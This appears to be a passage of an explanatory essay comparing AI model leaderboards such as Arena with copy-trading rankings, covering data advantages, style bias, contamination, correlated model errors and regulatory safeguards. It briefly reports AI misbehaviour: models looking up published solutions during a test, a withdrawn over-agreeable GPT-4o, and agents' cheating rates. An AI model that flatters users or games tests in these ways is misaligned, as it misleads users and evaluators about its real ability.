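Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that runs its own model can keep every question Arena's users send it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies often have several such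 models.

A model stops collecting data when Arena retires it. The researchers counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, but Arena had listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open models and 80% of closed ones. That difference is fairly small, so the lack of notice is the stronger complaint.

To test how much the data might help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small one. They gave each copy the same amount of training but drew 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples from Arena contests. Each copy then answered 500 difficult questions from ArenaHard, a test built from Arena users' questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

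| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data raised the model's win rate on Arena-style questions, as judged by GPT-4o, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, stayed about the same or fell slightly. If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, the higher win rate would add about 200 points on Arena's scale.

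Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, and leading developers would also gain much less from another batch of data than a small model does from its first. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, because ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's and the three copies differed only in their training examples.

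### Answers that win votes

Voters can reward the look of an answer as well as its content. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well. Even a mild preference can matter at the top of the table. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, voters pick the longer one 57% of the time. A developer whose model always gave the longer answer would gain

400 × log₁₀(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 49 points

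which is more than the distance between first and fifteenth place.

Arena can correct for this as it does for voters who favour the answer on the left, by adding a term for style to its formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + b × s)/400))

Here d is still the difference in the models' scores, s is the difference in style, such as length, and b is the number of points one unit of style is worth to voters. Arena estimates b from the votes, and it can vary with the task. When Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in its search contests, it returned to the uncorrected formula for that leaderboard while it studied the problem.

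Correcting a ranking for length and formatting can also remove real differences in quality. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. If better models tend to write longer answers, part of the measured effect of length is due to quality.

Flattery is harder to correct for because software can't count it as easily as words or bullet points. Training on users' approval can also produce a flattering model even when the developer isn't trying to win a leaderboard. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was excessively agreeable, a problem it traced partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

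The harshest criticism of Arena's voters comes from Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers and so competes with Arena's free votes. Its reviewers disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes they checked. In one case, voters had preferred an answer that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge also says that when someone asked the experimental Maverick for the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no direct answer.

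The 52% can't be a general error rate for Arena's votes. Surge would disagree with coin tosses about half the time, and if votes were no better, Arena's scores would not separate strong models from weak ones as clearly as they do. The figure is more plausible for contests between similar models, where careful judges often disagree too. Surge's examples are better evidence than its percentage. They show that some voters don't check facts, but they don't show how often this changes a model's rank.

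People can also try to influence a ranking by voting dishonestly. The risk is greatest when models have similar scores, because a few votes can change their order. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. It also filters out contests in which a model has revealed its identity. Outsiders can't easily tell how much manipulation these filters miss.

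### Questions the model has seen before

Benchmarks have no voters to please, but their questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. If a fraction c of the questions has leaked,

score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

where p is the model's success rate on unfamiliar questions and m is its success rate on leaked ones. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions and 95% of leaked ones. If a fifth of the test has leaked, it scores 67%. It would rank above a model that solves 65% of everything without having seen any of the questions, although the second model would be more useful on new work.

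Developers can train a model on test questions without trying to cheat, because they use enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people discuss and copy those questions. The models that Kouremetis caught looking up published solutions did something similar during the test.

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether a model's score falls. This works only if the new questions are equally hard. If every model's score falls by the same amount, the new test is probably harder, but if one model's score falls much further than the others', leaked questions are a likely explanation.

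People often ask the same things on Arena, so its questions are easier to learn in advance than one might expect of questions that come from users. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from the same month. Of the questions from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting very similar ones.

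Memorising those repeats would raise a score only a little. If a model had seen 9% of next month's questions and won 60% of those contests instead of 50%, its overall win rate would rise by 0.9 percentage points, or about six points on Arena's scale. The much larger gain in the training experiment suggests that developers benefit more from learning what kinds of questions voters ask and which answers they like.

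### Telling a better score from a better model

Training on users' questions isn't necessarily gaming, since most customers would want a company to study what people ask and improve its answers. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted narrowly to Arena. But MMLU tests academic knowledge, which a short course of training on chat conversations is unlikely to improve. The model may still have become better at answering everyday questions.

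We can distinguish the two by looking for improvement on tasks the developer didn't target. For example, "How many r's are there in strawberry?" became a popular question among Arena's users. A developer can add the correct answer to the training data or make the model better at counting letters. Either change will help the model win votes on that question, but only the second will help it count letters in other words. Similarly, a model that has learned to give clearer explanations should also do better with people who have never voted on Arena, while one that has learned to add headings and compliments may not.

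Followers of a leader who used opposed portfolios may learn within days whether the leader can make the profit they want, because they see the results of the next trades. But a model that is good only at pleasing voters can keep its high score indefinitely, because additional votes still measure only whether people like its answers.

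## What follows when many people rely on the same advisor

A popular advisor can cause problems that can't be seen in any single follower's account. People may copy one another's choice of advisor and ignore what they know themselves, which economists call an information cascade. They may crowd into the same share, job or road until the advice stops working. Or the advisor may be wrong, and then everyone who relies on it is wrong at once. These problems have different causes, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

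### How a few early choices can mislead everyone

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all make the same mistake. In a simple version of their argument, people choose in turn between two advisors, A and B, one of which is better. Each person has a private hint, such as a friend's experience, that points to the better advisor 70% of the time. Each also sees which advisor every earlier person chose, but not the hints those people had. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own hint.

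Suppose the first two people choose A. The third can work out that both had hints favouring A. Even if the third person's own hint favours B, the evidence is still two to one for A, so choosing A is sensible. The fourth person learns nothing from this choice, because the third would have chosen A whatever the hint. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone later, so thousands of people can end up with A because of two hints.

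If the first two people choose differently, their hints cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the worse advisor is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%

This is better than the 30% error rate of someone who relies on a single hint. But the crowd still wastes nearly all of its information, because 101 people who pooled their hints and went with the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

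A cascade is also easy to break. The crowd's choice is only about 84% reliable, no matter how many people have joined it, so someone with a test that is right 90% of the time should trust the test over the crowd.

Follower counts on copy-trading platforms could start a cascade because they show what people chose but not why. Popular leaders tend to attract more new followers, and Pan and colleagues found that follower numbers on eToro were much more unequal than returns. But neither pattern proves that people ignored their own evidence.

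Cascades should be weaker among AI users, because trying a model is easy and gives each person new evidence. But if one colleague recommends a model and nine others repeat the recommendation without trying it, an eleventh may mistake one person's experience for that of ten people.

### Overreaction on eToro

Automatic copying made a small average profit in euro–dollar trading on eToro. Users could also copy individual trades by hand from a public feed. These trades were rare, but they seem to have amplified the crowd's mood.

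For each day, Pan and colleagues calculated what share of hand-copied euro–dollar trades were bets on a rise, and did the same for trades people had chosen alone. The share typically varied by about 17 percentage points among the copied trades and 8 among the others. When people's own trades leaned one way, copied trades tended to lean the same way by 1.37 times as much. Pan and colleagues suggest that copying could turn a 60% majority into an 80% one, but their own model gives a much smaller increase:

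50 + 1.37 × (60 − 50) ≈ 64%

Part of the extra variation may have come from many people copying the same few trades. Eight coin tosses a day would produce about as much variation, although users probably copied several hundred trades on a typical day.

The copied trades also tended to be badly timed. When more of them were bets on a rise, the euro was usually lower the next day relative to its recent average (correlation −0.35). Trades that people chose alone were not correlated with later prices in this way. In a simulation, a trader who bet against the copiers whenever more than 65% of them agreed made money, especially over two or three days.

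This evidence of overreaction is suggestive but weak. It covers one currency pair for about a year, the correlation was significant only at the 10% level, and Pan and colleagues tried several ways of measuring the trend. The copiers can't have caused the reversals, because eToro's trades were far too small to move the euro. More likely, the copiers were reacting to the same price movements as larger traders, and lost together when those movements reversed.

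### When followers get in one another's way

Crowding can spoil good advice even when nobody overreacts. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a river each morning by a bridge or a tunnel, which are equally fast when equally busy. Without advice, 600 take the bridge and 400 the tunnel. An app correctly identifies the tunnel as quieter and sends all its users there. If a share x of drivers use the app, the tunnel carries

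400 + 600x

drivers. Both roads are equally busy when a sixth of drivers have the app. If half of them have it, 700 end up in the tunnel and only 300 on the bridge, so the app sends its users into the traffic jam that it has created.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, derived a general formula for the share of users at which such advice stops helping:

critical share = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

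Here e is how far other people's choices lean away from an even split, and q is the chance that each user picks the side those people tend to avoid. In the road example, e is 0.1 and q is 1, so the app stops helping once a sixth of drivers have it. If it sent each user the right way only 80% of the time, it would keep helping until a quarter of drivers had it. A more reliable advisor can therefore stop helping at a smaller share of users, because its users act more alike.

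An app that counts its users can avoid the jam. With 500 users, it could send 300 to the tunnel and 200 to the bridge, leaving 500 drivers on each. Separate copies of an AI model can't easily do this, since each normally answers one person without access to the others' recommendations.

Chong and colleagues tested the idea with 11 AI agents that repeatedly chose between two sides. Agents on the less crowded side gained a point, and the rest lost one. Some ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

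| Agents running on Pro | Pro's average score per round, minus Flash-Lite's |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

When all 11 ran on Pro, the stronger model, they lost 0.40 points each per round, compared with 0.26 when all ran on Flash-Lite. They would have lost about 0.25 by tossing coins, so the all-Pro group did worse than chance.

Chong and colleagues estimate that Pro's advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, but they played each mixture only two or three times. The advantage of a single Pro agent was smaller than its standard error, so it may not have existed. The loss with six Pro agents is more convincing because it appeared both times. But six of 11 is a majority, so any six agents with a common habit would lose whenever they acted on it. The experiment is better evidence that acting alike hurts agents than that a better model helps its first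 users.

Crowding matters most when people want something scarce. A good recipe still works when a thousand people follow it, but followers who copy a purchase can push up the price for one another. In Berk and Green's model of mutual funds, investors keep adding money until the manager's advantage is gone.

### Five advisors or one

Correlated errors can hurt people who aren't competing for anything. Suppose someone asks five advisors a yes-or-no question and goes with the majority. Each advisor is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

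10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If five advisors are each right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so consulting all five is no better than consulting one. If they give identical answers to half the questions and independent answers to the rest, the majority is right 87% of the time.

A common way to summarise this is to ask how many independent advisors a group is worth:

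effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of advisors and r is the correlation between their errors. In the half-and-half case r is 0.5, so five advisors are worth about 1.7.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) found that three AI models acted almost like a single advisor. From February to November 2026, Zhang collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When each model recommended either buying or selling a stock, all three recommended buying about 96% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as the average model. With independent errors, the majority would be expected to be right 64.9% of the time.

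The models probably differ more than these figures suggest. Zhang could include only the 189 cases in which all three recommended buying or selling rather than holding. Across all their recommendations, DeepSeek advised selling 27.5% of the time and Claude 1.8%. Models that nearly always recommend buying will also make nearly identical errors, even if they reason differently. Still, an investor would have been badly mistaken to treat three recommendations to buy as three separate reasons to do so.

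Correlation also determines how errors are spread across a population. Suppose 1,000 people face the same decision every day. They make an average of 50 errors a day if they share an advisor that errs 5% of the time, and 100 if each has a separate advisor that errs independently 10% of the time. The shared advisor halves the number of errors, but it is wrong for all 1,000 people on one day in 20 and right for everyone on the rest. With separate advisors, the daily number of errors would almost always be between 70 and 130.

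The shared advisor is clearly better for restaurant recommendations. It can be worse when many simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm, such as when everyone tries to sell the same asset or a hospital receives more patients than it can treat. If harm rises as a power of the number of failures, the shared advisor causes more harm on average when doubling the failures multiplies the harm by more than about 2.5.

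### A better algorithm that makes hiring worse

A shared algorithm can also reduce the average quality of decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

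If both firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it would have had an independent opinion about who was best, which can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the firms' own rankings that each firm would choose, even though sharing it leaves both worse off.

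Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does 60% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But their hires are worth a combined 2.47 points on average if both use the algorithm, and 2.48 if both use their own rankings.

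The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. At that accuracy, sharing the algorithm also produces better hires. The proof shows that a better algorithm can make things worse, but not that it usually does.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics exaggerate the dangers of a shared algorithm. They point out that separate decision-makers also make correlated errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, so replacing them with one algorithm may reduce diversity less than it does in the models. And if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm may change which applicants miss out, but not how many.

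Hedden and Raghavan also cite a result that when firms can freely choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it. Losing half the value would be serious, but that is the worst case. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also bounds the loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. None of these results covers the harm from everyone failing at once.

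### Whether the second-ranked model is any different

Someone worried about relying on the same AI as everybody else might choose the second-ranked model. How much this helps depends on how often the top models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

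More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had made them. Kim and colleagues' estimates for the 71 models imply that when two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy are both wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if they came from different companies and 76% if they came from the same one.

The questions may cause some of this agreement. One wrong answer may be more plausible than the others, or the official answer may be wrong, in which case good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Such questions would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's top models.

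A second model can still be a useful check. Suppose the first model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, and the second also gets five of those wrong. If they give the same wrong answer 74% of the time when both are wrong, they will agree on a mistake about 3.7 times in 100. They will disagree on the first model's other 6.3 errors, which gives the user a reason to investigate. A user who replaces the first model with the second gets no such warning. The figure of five shared errors is an assumption, but comparing advisors' answers can expose some mistakes even when their errors are highly correlated.

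Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation also suggests that using different models adds some diversity, but a limited amount. Each firm used a model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. With 20 firms using 20 different models, about 20% got none. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none, though a good system should reject unsuitable people more consistently than random choice does.

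In a related simulation where each firm filled one job, firms hired the best-qualified people when they used the latest model from each AI company. These models made less diverse errors than a random mix of old and new ones, but they were also more accurate. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

Models may be even more alike when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and measured how similar their answers were. Among 25 leading models, answers from different models had average similarity scores of 71% to 82%. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

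In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers with different ideas typically had similarity scores of 70% to 72% just because they responded to the same question. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that two answers share 80% of their ideas. They argue that Jiang and colleagues used too weak a comparison, answers to unrelated questions. But pairs in the original study still scored above 80% two to three times as often as answers with different ideas, so some of the effect remained.

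Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 604 of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Neither study included a matched group of people, so they don't establish that AI is less varied than humans. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett did compare the two and found that AI models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another more than people's did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied, so people who want different ideas may gain more from changing their instructions than from switching to the second-ranked model.

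### Herding among AI traders

AI traders can make the same trade without copying each other. Zhang's three models had no access to one another's answers, yet when all three recommended a trade, their recommendations nearly always agreed. In an information cascade, by contrast, traders see what others have done and ignore their own evidence.

Experiments at the US Federal Reserve suggest that AI agents are less prone to cascades than people. The agents followed others less often and relied mostly on their own information, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders. This doesn't contradict Zhang's result, because agents that don't follow each other can still make the same mistake if they run on the same model or interpret the same news in the same way.

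Simulated markets give mixed results. The survey describes one in which optimism spread among up to 1,000 AI investors until it produced bubbles, and another in which agents with similar instructions made correlated trades. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) adapted a laboratory market in which human traders usually create bubbles and crashes. The AI traders used less varied strategies than people but didn't reliably produce large bubbles. Similarity among traders can calm a market or endanger it, depending on whether they value the asset sensibly.

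*Machine Spirits* (2026) put AI agents in a simple asset market and found that different models behaved very differently. A market split among several companies' models may therefore be more varied than Zhang's recommendations suggest.

There is less evidence about people who take investment advice from chatbots. Zhang cites a study of investors' orders after ChatGPT's public launch, which found that trading became more one-sided in companies that are hard to evaluate. We would expect this if many investors began getting the same interpretation from the same source, but the timing can't show that the people placing those orders had used ChatGPT. The survey found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets.

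### When one shared advisor is better

People shouldn't choose a bad advisor just to be different. In the earlier example, the shared advisor made half as many errors as the separate ones, and a model that makes a tenth as many would be hard to refuse. People have to weigh the risk of everyone failing together against the separate failures that the better advisor prevents.

A shared advisor can also combine many opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, where each firm had its own noisy estimate of each candidate's quality. Firms that all used the average of these estimates made the best hires. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. Averaging worked well because the estimates' errors were independent. Averaging the three models' stock recommendations would have added almost nothing.

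Faults in a shared model can also be repaired faster. Suppose developers notice each fault after it has harmed 1,000 people. One fault in a shared model harms 1,000 people before the developer fixes it for everyone. If 20 separate models each have a different fault, 20,000 people are harmed. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination, which may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in many.

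But a fault is harder to notice when users have nothing to compare the advisor with. Artificial Analysis could show that Microsoft's Azure was hosting a weaker version of gpt-oss-120b because other companies hosted the same model and got better results. If Azure had been the only host, people might have taken its lower score as the model's true ability.

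## Rules and designs that could protect people who follow rankings

The most familiar protection for investors is a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results, but it barely changes what they choose. Rules about which traders may be copied, how those traders earn money and what a leaderboard shows first are more promising, though researchers have tested few of them directly. AI leaderboards have voluntarily adopted some equivalent safeguards, which no law appears to require.

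### What regulators ask of copy-trading firms

In May 2025 IOSCO published five good practices for firms that offer copy trading, though national regulators do not have to adopt them. Under these practices, a firm should work out which licences it needs, monitor how it and its leaders advertise, have procedures for choosing and removing leaders, regularly review leaders' conduct and followers' results, and look for conflicts of interest in how it pays leaders.

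The European Union has more detailed guidance from its securities regulator, ESMA, in the *Supervisory Briefing on supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading* (2023). The briefing explains how national authorities should apply binding laws, though it isn't binding itself.

ESMA closes some obvious ways around the rule that fully automatic copying counts as managing a client's portfolio. Suppose a platform gives followers ten minutes to cancel each trade and then places it. The firm is still managing a portfolio, because the trade goes ahead if the follower does nothing. Approving all future trades in advance doesn't count as a decision about each one, and neither does setting a loss limit. Crypto firms should probably expect the same treatment, since the EU's crypto law defines portfolio management in similar terms, according to an official answer reproduced in MiCA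 WTF's *Does automated trading fall within the scope of MiCA crypto-asset services?*

A firm that manages portfolios has to check suitability, which means finding out about each client's finances, experience, aims and tolerance for losses, and making sure that the trades fit. Leaders can't do this because they don't see the results of these checks. ESMA therefore expects the firm to select leaders, evaluate their trading and limit what they can pass on. If a leader who has always bought large-company shares starts betting borrowed money on currencies, the firm's software should stop those trades from reaching a cautious follower.

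Firms must also make sure that leaders have some minimum skill, experience or knowledge, and must tell followers about certain payments to leaders. ESMA suggests that supervisors ask whether a leader's pay depends on the number of followers or the value of copied trades. Past results should not be the most prominent part of an advertisement. They should cover five years, or complete 12-month periods if the service is newer. A front page that ranks leaders by 30-day return would be hard to defend under that standard.

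These duties cost money. Most brokers don't have a portfolio-management licence and pay another company to provide the service, according to the industry newsletter TradeInformer's *ESMA is mad about copy trading*. One respondent to IOSCO's consultation doubted that copy trading has every feature of portfolio management, and another thought IOSCO had said too much about the risks and too little about the benefits. But IOSCO received only seven responses, four from market regulators, so they are a poor guide to what the industry thinks.

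Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Many platforms operate from abroad, where their customers' regulator has no power over them. Often the regulator can only add a platform to a public warning list.

### Should leaders have the duties of an adviser?

Guan argues in *Copy Trading and the Rise of the Shadow Intermediary* (2026) that leaders in the United States manage other people's money without the duties that normally come with the job. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires people in the business of giving paid advice about securities to act in their clients' best interests. Copy-trading platforms reply that followers keep the money in their own accounts and direct it themselves. Guan considers this a technicality, because a follower whose account automatically repeats every trade has handed over the decisions.

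The distinction can be slight for followers. On the American app dub, they copy "premium" portfolios and those created by ordinary users in the same way. A registered adviser owned by the company manages the premium portfolios and owes a legal duty to the people who copy them, but it does not supervise the others.

Guan would also ban leaders from taking a share of profits, or at least make them bear part of the losses. American advisers can generally take a share of profits only from wealthy clients, and she gives the thresholds as 1.1 million dollars under management or a net worth of 2.2 million. Yet a leader with no qualifications can take one from someone who has committed 500 dollars.

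A duty to followers could also cover misconduct that fraud law might miss. In a "pump and dump", a fraudster buys a share, spreads false stories to raise its price, and sells. A leader with enough followers can raise the price without false stories, because the leader's purchase triggers theirs. Guan warns that this could make the leader hard to sue, since American fraud claims usually depend on a false or misleading statement.

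She concedes that full adviser duties would probably shrink the copy-trading business and might end it. Platforms could pass the costs on to users, and some good leaders might leave along with the bad. Japan's registration rule has probably kept copy trading rare there.

To support her proposal, Guan cites research by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, who found that brokers sold better products when they had a legal duty to their clients. The comparison with leaders is imperfect because a broker can usually find a better product to sell, but a leader with no lasting skill can't become a good trader by owing followers a duty. The duty would do more to stop leaders from gambling with followers' money than to improve their judgement.

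### Do warnings about past performance work?

American fund advertisements that quote past returns must warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. In *Worthless Warnings?*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) showed people advertisements for successful funds with or without this warning. The participants were more than 500 students, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*. Those who saw the warning were just as willing to invest as those who didn't, and expected the same returns, CBS News reported. The students already knew that investments carry no guarantee, so they could take the warning to mean that a strong record was a good sign but not a promise. A blunter warning, that funds which beat their peers "generally do not outperform them in the future", worked better.

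Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, found the same misreading. They asked 167 people to compare 4, 7 or 11 quarters of records for two invented funds with equal average returns, one rising steadily and the other showing no pattern. On a nine-point scale, preference for the rising fund averaged 5.6 with the shortest record and 7.0 with the longest. The standard warning about past performance made no difference, although 81% of those who saw it recognised it afterwards. People agreed with the warning but thought it meant that past performance was "a helpful but uncertain indicator".

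This is awkward for ESMA's five-year rule. A longer record usually contains more information, but it can also make a lucky run more persuasive.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Johnson and colleagues tried a warning that mutual funds "cannot perform any better than luck" and that their past performance is irrelevant. The warning made people less willing to buy, though the statistical evidence was borderline. Moving it to the top of the advertisement had no detectable effect. The warning is also overstated, and less accurate than Mercer and colleagues' version, because very poor funds do tend to stay poor and high fees reliably reduce returns.

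Telling people what to look at instead improved their choices the most. In *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021) had about 1,600 Americans choose 60 times between a cheap fund and an expensive one that were otherwise equally good on average, with a bonus that depended on their returns. Some participants saw the standard warning, and others saw a message that "funds with low fees have the highest future results". The table shows how often they chose the cheap fund.

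| Participants and type of fund | No warning | Standard warning | Message about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had owned shares, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Had owned shares, actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Had never owned shares, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning had no overall effect, but people who knew little about finance chose the cheap fund less often when they saw it. The message about fees helped most where people had done worst. That message contained the answer to the game, which makes its success less surprising.

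Practice helped participants less than the message did. In the index-fund experiments, the two funds' fees differed by 0.05 percentage points a month, while the gap between their monthly returns varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the cheaper fund did better in only about 51% of months. Over 60 rounds, the share of choices going to that fund rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

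A copy-trading platform can't predict which leader will do best, but it could point followers to a specific alternative, an index fund. It could show the fund's return and cost next to what the past year's front-page leaders earned for their followers after reaching the front page. Nobody appears to have tested such a message on a real platform.

### Changing the list and the leader's incentives

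Changing the list probably has a bigger effect than adding a warning to it. TraderWagon's redesign and Morningstar's new star formula both seem to have changed where people put their money. But a new default ranking helps followers only if it puts better leaders at the top.

Ranking by risk-adjusted return is a partial solution. It improved results in Dorfleitner and colleagues' tests, but not enough to beat a market benchmark, and it fails for leaders whose losses are rare and large. Suppose a leader has a 2% chance each month of losing 60% and otherwise gains 1%. The strategy loses 0.22% a month on average, but the leader has a 78% chance of getting through a year without a loss. The steady gains would then put that leader at the top of any risk-adjusted list.

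Requiring a minimum record of five years would catch more of these leaders, since only 30% would get through that period unharmed. It would also exclude nearly everyone on a platform where the median portfolio lasts less than three days. A one-year minimum would be easier to meet but would miss most of the danger in this example.

Guan's proposal to calculate results across all of a leader's portfolios, including the closed ones, has a stronger case. ZuluTrade allows up to ten accounts per leader. If each account has an even chance of making money in any month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the ten makes money three months in a row is

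1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

A follower who sees only that account learns almost nothing. Combining the results of all ten accounts prevents this trick, provided the platform checks identities well enough to stop leaders from opening accounts in other people's names. Guan would also require leaders to keep portfolios open for a minimum time, and would show profits in dollars as well as percentages so that followers could recognise a 100% gain on one dollar.

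Making leaders share losses changes their incentives. In the earlier example, a leader who took a tenth of followers' profits earned more from a bad gamble than from a steady trade. If the leader also had to pay a tenth of followers' losses, the gamble would cost the leader 550 dollars on average, while the steady trade would still earn 550. But a failed gamble would leave the leader owing 5,000 dollars, so the platform would have to collect a deposit. A minimum stake works similarly and is easier to enforce, though it keeps out skilled people who have little money.

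The evidence for a cooling-off period, a delay between choosing a leader and starting to copy, is indirect. In an experiment by Ontario's securities regulator, which IOSCO describes, people trading with play money made 18% more trades if they could copy a "high performing" user. If making copying easier increases trading, a delay might reduce it, but this is a conjecture. So is the other possible benefit, that a two-week wait would let people see some results from after the streak that attracted them.

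Loss limits, which stop the copying after a set fall, are less useful than they sound. A follower with a 20% limit still loses half if the price halves before the software can sell. In the laboratory experiment with four assets, even the best selling rule barely improved the riskiest asset's average result. Some platforms act earlier by rating each leader's risk and blocking copying above a threshold. That could prevent the worst mismatches, but some regulators told IOSCO that firms did not oversee their controls on leaders effectively.

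### What AI leaderboards had adopted by late 2026

Most of these changes have an AI equivalent, and Arena in particular has introduced several of them.

| Safeguard | Adopted? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of error and tied ranks | Yes, on Arena | Arena publishes both |
| Scores shrunk toward the average | Apparently not | Arena marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive |
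| Results for every tested version | No | Developers can still test several versions on Arena and keep the results private |
| Proof that the ranked model is the public one | Partly | Arena requires written confirmation and removes a model that differs until it can test the public version |
| Separate rankings for different tasks | Yes | Arena has separate lists for chat, coding and other uses, and Artificial Analysis tests four categories of work |
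| Safety results beside capability | Partly | Arena added an Alignment Index for agents in October, and Gray Swan publishes cheating rates separately |

Tied ranks are only a partial remedy if one of the tied models still appears first, because position alone can attract followers, as it did on the Wall Street Journal's fund lists. A leaderboard could list tied models from cheapest to most expensive, so that users could at least use the order to compare prices.

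Shrinking scores would matter most for new models. Suppose the true scores of leading models have an SD of 10 points. A newcomer with 500 votes scores 30 points above the group's average, and an established model with a margin of ±5 scores 12 points above it. Luck has an SD of about 15.5 points for the newcomer and 2.5 for the established model, so the best estimates are

newcomer: 30 × 10² / (10² + 15.5²) ≈ 9 points above average

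established model: 12 × 10² / (10² + 2.5²) ≈ 11 points above average

The newcomer would move from first place to second until more votes came in. A developer could fairly object that new models tend to be better than old ones. If so, the leaderboard should shrink a newcomer's score towards the average for other recent models.

Developers can reasonably object to publishing every version they test, since that would reveal products they might never release. Publishing only the number of versions would be a useful compromise. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 27 could allow for the luck involved in picking the highest score, but not for any real tuning to voters' tastes.

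Written confirmation that two models are identical is only a promise. Testing the public version again gives better evidence, and the test needs repeating because developers and hosting companies can change a model later. Comparing hosts also matters, because the copy of gpt-oss-120b on Azure was weaker than copies on other hosts.

Separate task rankings and safety results help people judge whether a ranking is valid, but only if they read beyond the first list. Someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised currently has to know that a second leaderboard exists to find the agent's cheating rate. That rate should appear in the same row as the capability score.

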